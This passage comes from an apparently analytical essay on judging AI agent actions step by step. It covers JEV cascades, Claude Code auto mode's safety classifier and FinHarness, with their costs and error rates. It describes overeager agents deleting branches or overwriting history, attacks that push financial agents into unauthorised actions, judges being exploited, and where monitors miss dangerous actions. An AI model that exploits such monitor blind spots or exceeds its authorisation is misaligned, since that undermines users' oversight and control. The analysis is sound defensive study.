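| 31.5% | RewardBench and JudgeBench together | $39.52 | $6.18 |
| 64.8% | JudgeBench | $79.94 | $10.22 |
| 74.2% | The two live tests together | $91.35 | $11.37 |
| Every step, without JEV | – | $121.40 | $13.22 |

When it escalates 31.5% of steps, the cascade cuts the bill by two thirds without caching and by about half with it. With caching, the cascade would cost more than the frontier judge alone if it escalated over 89% of steps, so breaking even is somewhat harder than without caching.

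The cost also depends on where the escalated steps fall in the run, because later steps have more text before them. If the 63 escalated steps were the last 63 of the run, the cost without caching would be about $65 instead of $39.52. This could happen if the record becomes harder for JEV to judge as it grows.

Input length is a more serious obstacle. Li and colleagues list a limit of about 32,000 tokens for JEV 1.13, and the reference trajectory passes that at step 22, so the $1.27 is a notional price for that version. A developer could give JEV only the latest 20 steps, which would reduce its cost to about 25 cents. But JEV's confidence would reflect only the text it received, so it might confidently approve deleting a folder because the step that showed the folder's contents had been cut. Torchcast Decision 27B, an open decision model in the same comparison, accepts about 256,000 tokens,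 or 174 steps.

Some purposes allow cheaper options. Cached judging at every fifth step costs $3.56 but leaves the other steps unjudged. If hindsight judging is acceptable, a frontier judge can label all 200 steps in one reading for $1.20. Adding JEV to that would more than double the input cost, since the frontier judge has to read the whole run even if it labels only the uncertain steps. A cascade makes the most sense when every step needs a separate judgment from its prefix, as it does for blocking actions or MONA-style rewards.

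### From single answers to agent steps

All of these cascades judged finished answers or other short texts. Li and colleagues say they did not test whether JEV's confidence is as useful inside an agent, where one error affects the steps after it. By their figures, JEV was wrong on 1.8% of the RewardBench verdicts that a threshold of 0.9 would accept, and on 5.7% of those on JudgeBench. If agent steps behaved like either benchmark, a 200-step run would contain roughly three or four wrong verdicts that the stronger judge never reviewed.

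The closest evidence comes from *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), which compares JEV with GLM, a general language model, on whole traces of completed agent runs. On two of the test sets, JEV had higher recall, meaning it found more of the cases it was meant to flag, but GLM's flags were more often correct. The paper suggests using compact judges such as JEV to pick out traces for closer investigation. That would help someone search a large archive of runs, but the results don't show that JEV's confidence identifies the right steps to pass on within a run.

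Passing on uncertain cases would have worked poorly in one published example, the heated-mug run from Liu and colleagues' study, because JEV's confidence was higher for two wrong verdicts than for a correct one. Its prefix scores for whether an action helped were 0.79 for putting the cold mug away and 0.20 for opening the microwave. As yes-or-no verdicts, both are wrong, with confidence of 0.79 and 0.80. JEV correctly judged that putting the hot mug away helped, with confidence of 0.68. A threshold of 0.75 would have accepted both errors and escalated the correct verdict. A threshold of 0.9 would have escalated all three, along with the other four actions whose scores appear in the previous section. This is a single run that illustrates a known weakness, so it is weak evidence of how often JEV's confidence is higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones.

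An agent trained on the cascade's verdicts could learn to exploit JEV's errors, as with any small judge, and the stronger judge would never see the errors JEV made confidently. The share of steps escalated might fall as this happens, which would look like a saving. A developer could guard against this by also sending the stronger judge a random sample of the steps JEV was confident about. For the reference trajectory, seven extra steps would cost about 40 cents with caching. People would also need to check some of the sampled steps, because both judges make some of the same mistakes.

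JEV could be tested directly on the 8,509 agent steps that already have expert labels in AgentProcessBench. Running it on all of them would cost less than $4, even at 10,000 tokens per judgment, and would show whether its wrong verdicts have lower confidence than its right ones. The experts labelled those steps with the whole run in view, so some disagreements would arise because JEV did not have the later steps.

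## Claude Code auto mode and FinHarness: judging actions before they run

Unlike the cascades in the previous section, Claude Code auto mode and FinHarness work inside an agent's run, judging each action before it runs. Their judgments are narrower than those of most step judges, covering whether an action is permitted or safe but not whether it helps in the long run. Neither system is designed to stop an agent from wasting its run by, for example, reading the same file forty times. Their verdicts therefore can't replace the step scores that a developer needs for training, or MONA's forecasts, but they do show how a developer can afford to judge individual actions in a long run.

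### The actions auto mode skips

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a developer's files and runs commands on their machine. By default, it asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes further than the user authorised, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In one incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a project on a remote server.

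Most actions never reach the classifier. A fixed list lets through tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Users can add rules, for example to always allow a code formatter. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, since it would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Auto mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because the developer can review those edits later with version control. That leaves the classifier to judge shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

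Exempting all edits in the project assumes that such edits are fairly harmless. Anthropic has since narrowed the exemption. According to its *permission modes* documentation, the classifier now also checks edits to certain protected files in the project, such as those that configure Claude Code itself.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts that deliberately left the permitted scope or the level of risk unclear. According to besthub.dev's summary of the results, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits exempt from the classifier. Every unsafe edit among them therefore counted as a miss. Ordinary coding sessions probably contain fewer ambiguous requests, so the exemption may do less harm there. But it still depends on the tool and the folder, regardless of what a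 particular edit does.

### One token first, reasoning after a flag

For each remaining action, the classifier first writes a single token, "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is "no", the action runs. Otherwise, a second stage reads the same prompt with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning before a verdict. The classifier therefore writes out its reasoning only for flagged actions, and nearly all of the second prompt comes from the cache because only the end has changed.

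Auto mode therefore escalates flagged actions, not uncertain verdicts as the cascades that started with JEV did.

Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained real overeager actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards, and the third contained synthetic attempts to send private data outside.

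| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the first stage was right to flag. The share of dangerous actions that get through both stages is

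first-stage misses + (1 − first-stage misses) × share of flagged dangerous actions that the second stage clears

For the overeager actions, this is 0.066 + 0.934 × 0.11 ≈ 0.17, so the second stage wrongly cleared about 11% of those it received. It wrongly cleared about 4% of the data leaks it received.

A better second stage could lower the 17% miss rate to 6.6% at best, because actions the first stage allows run without ever reaching the second. Both stages must agree to block an action, so adding the second stage can only reduce false blocks and increase misses. To get below 6.6%, Anthropic would have to improve the first stage or send some of the actions it allows to the second.

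The 17% is itself quite uncertain, because it comes from 52 cases. If it represents nine misses, a 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.)

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it would treat "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix that was worth its side effects. More written reasoning may not help either, since these extra mistakes come from the reasoning stage.

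### How errors add up over a run

A false-block rate of 0.4% is low for one action but not for a long run. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n judged actions is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^n

| Judged actions | Expected false blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 500 | 2 | 87% |

So if the classifier judged all 200 actions in the reference trajectory, a run with no dangerous actions would still have a 55% chance of at least one false block. Exempting 150 of those actions would also lower that chance, to 18%. With the first stage alone, judging all 200 would produce about 17 false blocks on average.

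Auto mode can tolerate some false blocks because a block doesn't end the run. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue, so a false block typically leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. With the first stage alone, roughly a quarter of runs with 200 judged actions would reach the limit of 20 through false blocks. With both stages, independent false blocks would almost never reach either limit, and three in a row would happen in about one such run in 80,000.

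In practice, though, false blocks are probably not independent. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If it doesn't recognise a company's file server, for example, it may block every upload to that server. At the same average error rate, false blocks would then occur in fewer runs, with several in each.

Misses accumulate as well. If an overeager agent attempts four dangerous actions in a run, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 53% of the time. This again assumes that the errors are independent, but a classifier that is wrong about what the user authorised may repeat the same mistake on all four.

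A company's block rate alone doesn't show how often the classifier was right to block an action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, a harmless session with 26 judged actions would also have a 10% chance of including a block. Someone would have to review the blocked actions to find out how many were blocked correctly.

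### What the classifier reads

As of March, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as the exact text of a command. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't justify a bad action to the classifier. It also removes everything the tools returned, including files and web pages, because these may contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them.

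Shortening the record this way also seems to make the classifier more accurate. When Anthropic put the agent's messages and tool results back, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. These comparisons used the small set of overeager actions, so they only tentatively support a shorter record.

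The shorter record leaves out some information that the classifier may need. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a job but doesn't give the job's ID, and the agent cancels job abc123. The record doesn't show whether the agent found that ID in a search result or made it up.

Anthropic has since restored a few facts that matter for particular decisions. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier is also given whether the destination is public. These facts add very little text. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by supplying more context of this kind. The miss rate on Apollo's tests fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in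 Claude Code* (2026).

When Claude Code assigns part of a task to a second agent, the first agent writes the instructions, but they look like the user's in the second agent's record. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts, while the user's real messages are still available. It checks again when the second agent finishes, but can then only attach a warning to the report because the actions have already happened.

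### What auto mode costs

Anthropic has described the cost of auto mode only in general terms. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says it may have a small effect on token use, cost and delay, and the August announcement refers to "a small number of extra tokens per tool call". When Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, each judged action waits for an extra round trip to the server. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now runs the check as part of the agent's own model requests, so there are no separate calls to pay for.

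The reference trajectory gives a rough idea of what exemptions and a shorter record can save. I assume that every fourth action reaches the classifier and that the user's messages and tool calls make up a tenth of the record, or 150 tokens per step. Both fractions are guesses, and an agent that writes long files would have much longer tool calls. The table shows the input costs at the illustrative prices.

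| Actions judged | Record | No caching | Cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Full | $121.40 | $13.22 |
| 50 | Full | $30.80 | $4.16 |
| 200 | Shortened | $12.86 | $1.40 |
| 50 | Shortened | $3.26 | $0.44 |

With caching, the two measures together reduce the cost to about a thirtieth of the original. The amount of text still grows with the square of the number of steps, but from a much smaller base.

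The second stage adds little to the cost. If the first stage flags 8.5% of the 50 actions and the second writes 500 tokens about each flagged action, the second stage's reading and writing cost about 7 cents. Writing 500 tokens about all 50 actions would cost 50 cents for the output alone, more than all the cached reading costs.

The price also depends on which model judges the actions. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and Claude Sonnet 5 is now the default. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares ways of approving a coding agent's actions, ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest judge tested on OSWorld-Pro.

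### Auto mode compared with human approval

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on three of its subscription plans, and stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's tokens. By then, users who had to approve actions themselves were approving 97% of requests.

To find out whether those approvals were careful, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once per session, Anthropic replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

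Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. Session length did not affect the classifier. A person who has to approve every step of a long run may therefore provide very little protection by the end.

The study probably understates how well a careful developer would do, because the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. The 89% also doesn't replace the earlier miss rate of 17%, because the commands in the study were obviously dangerous, while overeager actions often look like reasonable steps toward what the user asked for.

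Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This fits the study's results, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. For example, developers may be more likely to choose manual approval when they expect a task to be risky.

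Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The error rate per action matters more in longer runs because they contain more judged actions.

People seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual requests. A developer could therefore have people approve the plan and leave most individual actions to a model. Before auto mode came out, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving car company, built a similar system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and a person reviewed the sensitive ones.

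### How FinHarness chooses a judge

*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system for agents that handle financial tasks, such as approving loans or transferring money. FinHarness decides which of two judges to call before either has read the proposed action. Written rules first give the action a risk score between 0 and 1. One rule scores tool use from 0.10 for the least powerful tools to 0.80 for the most powerful. Other rules check for unusually large amounts, unsupported claims in the user's request, and important changes made without an earlier check. The action's risk score is the highest score from any rule, and computing it requires no language model.

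FinHarness then adds up the scores of the current step and the four before it:

risk sum at step t = s_t + s_(t−1) + s_(t−2) + s_(t−3) + s_(t−4)

If the sum is greater than 1.0, GPT-4o judges the action. Otherwise, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini does. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, an attempt to get a false invoice approved produces five steps that each score 0.22. The sum is 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after the fifth, so GPT-4o judges the fifth step. A confidence threshold applied to each step separately might never escalate any of them, because none looks very risky alone.

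Each step goes to only one of the judges. In a cascade that starts with JEV, the escalated cases cost c1 + c2 because both judges read them. With FinHarness, the average cost per step is

(1 − p)·c1 + p·c2

where p is the share of steps sent to the expensive judge. This saves the cheap judge's fee on escalated steps, but the choice then depends on the rules alone. The cheap judge can't ask for a second opinion when a case confuses it.

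The judge returns one of three verdicts. "Safe" allows the action and "unsafe" blocks it. If the verdict is "uncertain", the agent gets a list of the rules the action triggered and decides whether to refuse, change its plan, ask a person or continue.

### FinHarness's results

Jia and colleagues tested FinHarness on FinVault, a benchmark with 107 legitimate requests and 107 attacks, which try to get the agent to do something unauthorised. GPT-4o-mini was the agent in every test. The table leaves out some of the other safety systems they compared.

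| Judge | Legitimate requests approved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini at every step, with the last five steps | 35.5% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o at every step, with the last five steps | 36.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o at every step, with the full history | 36.4% | 20.6% |
| FinHarness | 39.3% | 15.0% |
| FinHarness, always using GPT-4o | 37.4% | 8.4% |
| FinHarness, judging after the action | 46.7% | 19.6% |

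FinHarness did about as well as using GPT-4o to judge every step, but it called GPT-4o for only a fifth of its judgments. Their rates of successful attacks differed by 2.8 percentage points, which is three cases and could easily be due to chance. Even without a judge, the agent approved fewer than half of the legitimate requests, so much of the legitimate work left undone was due to the agent itself.

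Using GPT-4o for every judgment in FinHarness reduced the number of successful attacks from 16 to 9, but took 4.7 times as many GPT-4o calls (646 instead of 138). Jia and colleagues counted calls, not tokens, and the setup with 138 GPT-4o calls also made 547 calls to a cheaper judge. If each cheaper call cost a thirtieth as much as a GPT-4o call, using GPT-4o for every judgment would cost about four times as much as using both judges. For an agent that can move large sums of money, seven more successful attacks could cost far more than 508 extra GPT-4o calls.

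The risk sum doesn't seem to have distinguished attacks from legitimate requests. FinHarness sent GPT-4o 19.8% of the steps in attacks and 20.3% of the steps in legitimate requests. Jia and colleagues explain that the sum reflects how risky the tools are, and legitimate requests use risky tools too. Spending more on checking those steps may still be sensible, since a mistake with a powerful tool does more harm. But they didn't compare the risk sum with sending a random fifth of the steps to GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show how much the sum contributed.

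The evidence is stronger for the rules' other function, informing the judge and the agent. FinHarness let through 8.4% of the attacks when GPT-4o judged every step, compared with 17.8% when GPT-4o judged without the rules and the selected history. FinHarness's agent also refused 32 attacks by itself, compared with 9 when GPT-4o-mini judged every step without FinHarness.

Judging after the action raised approvals to 46.7%, because the judge could also use its result. As with hindsight judging, this information came too late to prevent harm, and more attacks succeeded.

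OpenAI released both judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in 2024. Today's cheap models may miss fewer attacks, which would reduce the benefit of escalating. Jia and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, in place of GPT-4o. FinHarness then approved 35.5% of the legitimate requests and let through 13.1% of the attacks. They ran each test once, and one percentage point is about one case.

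The saving may also be smaller in long runs. The FinVault runs averaged only 3.2 judged steps, so the risk sum usually covered fewer than five scores. In a 200-step run it would almost always cover five, and GPT-4o, the expensive judge, would check every step where those five averaged more than 0.20. If an agent's ordinary actions scored 0.30 each, the sum would stay at 1.5 and GPT-4o would judge every action after the first few. A developer would have to reset the threshold using runs as long as those the agent will actually do.

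### A limit of two earlier steps

FinHarness also limits how much the judge reads. Along with the current request and the proposed action, the judge receives at most two earlier steps. One is the riskier of the two steps just before the action. The other can come from anywhere earlier in the run, and FinHarness chooses it by a score:

0.6 × similarity in meaning + 0.3 × overlap in names, accounts and documents + 0.1 if the step only looked up information

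If both rules choose the same step, the judge receives it once. A small model on the developer's computer measures the similarity, so choosing the steps adds no language model fees.

With the same limit on the reference trajectory, each call would read a prompt of 1,000 tokens and three steps of 1,500 tokens:

200 × (1,000 + 3 × 1,500) = 1,100,000 tokens

At the illustrative price, that costs $4.40, a third as much as cached prefix judging. The cost grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a run of 400 steps would cost $8.80, while cached prefix judging would cost about $50.40.

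Caching saves little on the shorter prompts, because the two earlier steps they include change from call to call. Caching only the fixed instructions would reduce the $4.40 cost to about $3.68. On runs of fewer than about 50 steps, sending the full record with caching would cost less than sending two recalled steps at full price, so a developer with short runs has little reason to leave anything out.

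Sending each call to one of two judges would save more. If a fifth of the 200 calls went to the frontier judge and the rest to a model at a thirtieth of the price, reading would cost about $1.00 in total.

### What a short history can miss

The FinVault results can't show whether two earlier steps are enough for a long run. Each case has only about three judged steps, so two recalled steps often cover everything that came before. Giving GPT-4o the full history instead of the last five steps didn't help, probably for the same reason. At the end of the reference trajectory, FinHarness would have to choose two of the 199 earlier steps.

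Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder whose contents it listed forty steps earlier. FinHarness might find the earlier step, since both steps name the same folder. If the agent learned that the folder was important from a message about "last year's tax records", that message would be harder to find. Auto mode's classifier reads commands from much further back but not their results, so it would have neither the list of files nor the message unless Claude Code supplied them separately.

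A judge that sees only a few steps can also miss overspending. If a user sets a budget of $5,000 and the agent makes six purchases of $1,000 each, a judge given the current purchase and two earlier ones has evidence of only $3,000. Choosing the two most relevant earlier steps doesn't solve this, because all six purchases are needed to show that the agent exceeded the budget. An ordinary program could keep the running total and add it to every prompt using only a few tokens. FinHarness's risk sum similarly tells the judge that risk has built up, but it covers only five steps and doesn't include the amount spent.

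A risk sum can also stay low throughout a harmful run. In one failure that Jia and colleagues examined, an agent opened confidential pay records outside the scope of its audit. The sum never passed 1.0 in ten judged steps, so GPT-4o reviewed none of them. Keeping a longer history for GPT-4o would not have changed the outcome.

A user's instructions can also be lost when a Claude Code session gets very long. The program shortens the conversation to make room, which can remove a message telling the agent not to publish anything. The classifier checks the conversation for such limits each time it judges an action, so it would no longer find this one. Anthropic recommends that users who need a firm guarantee write the limit as a rule in their settings, which Claude Code applies without calling the classifier.
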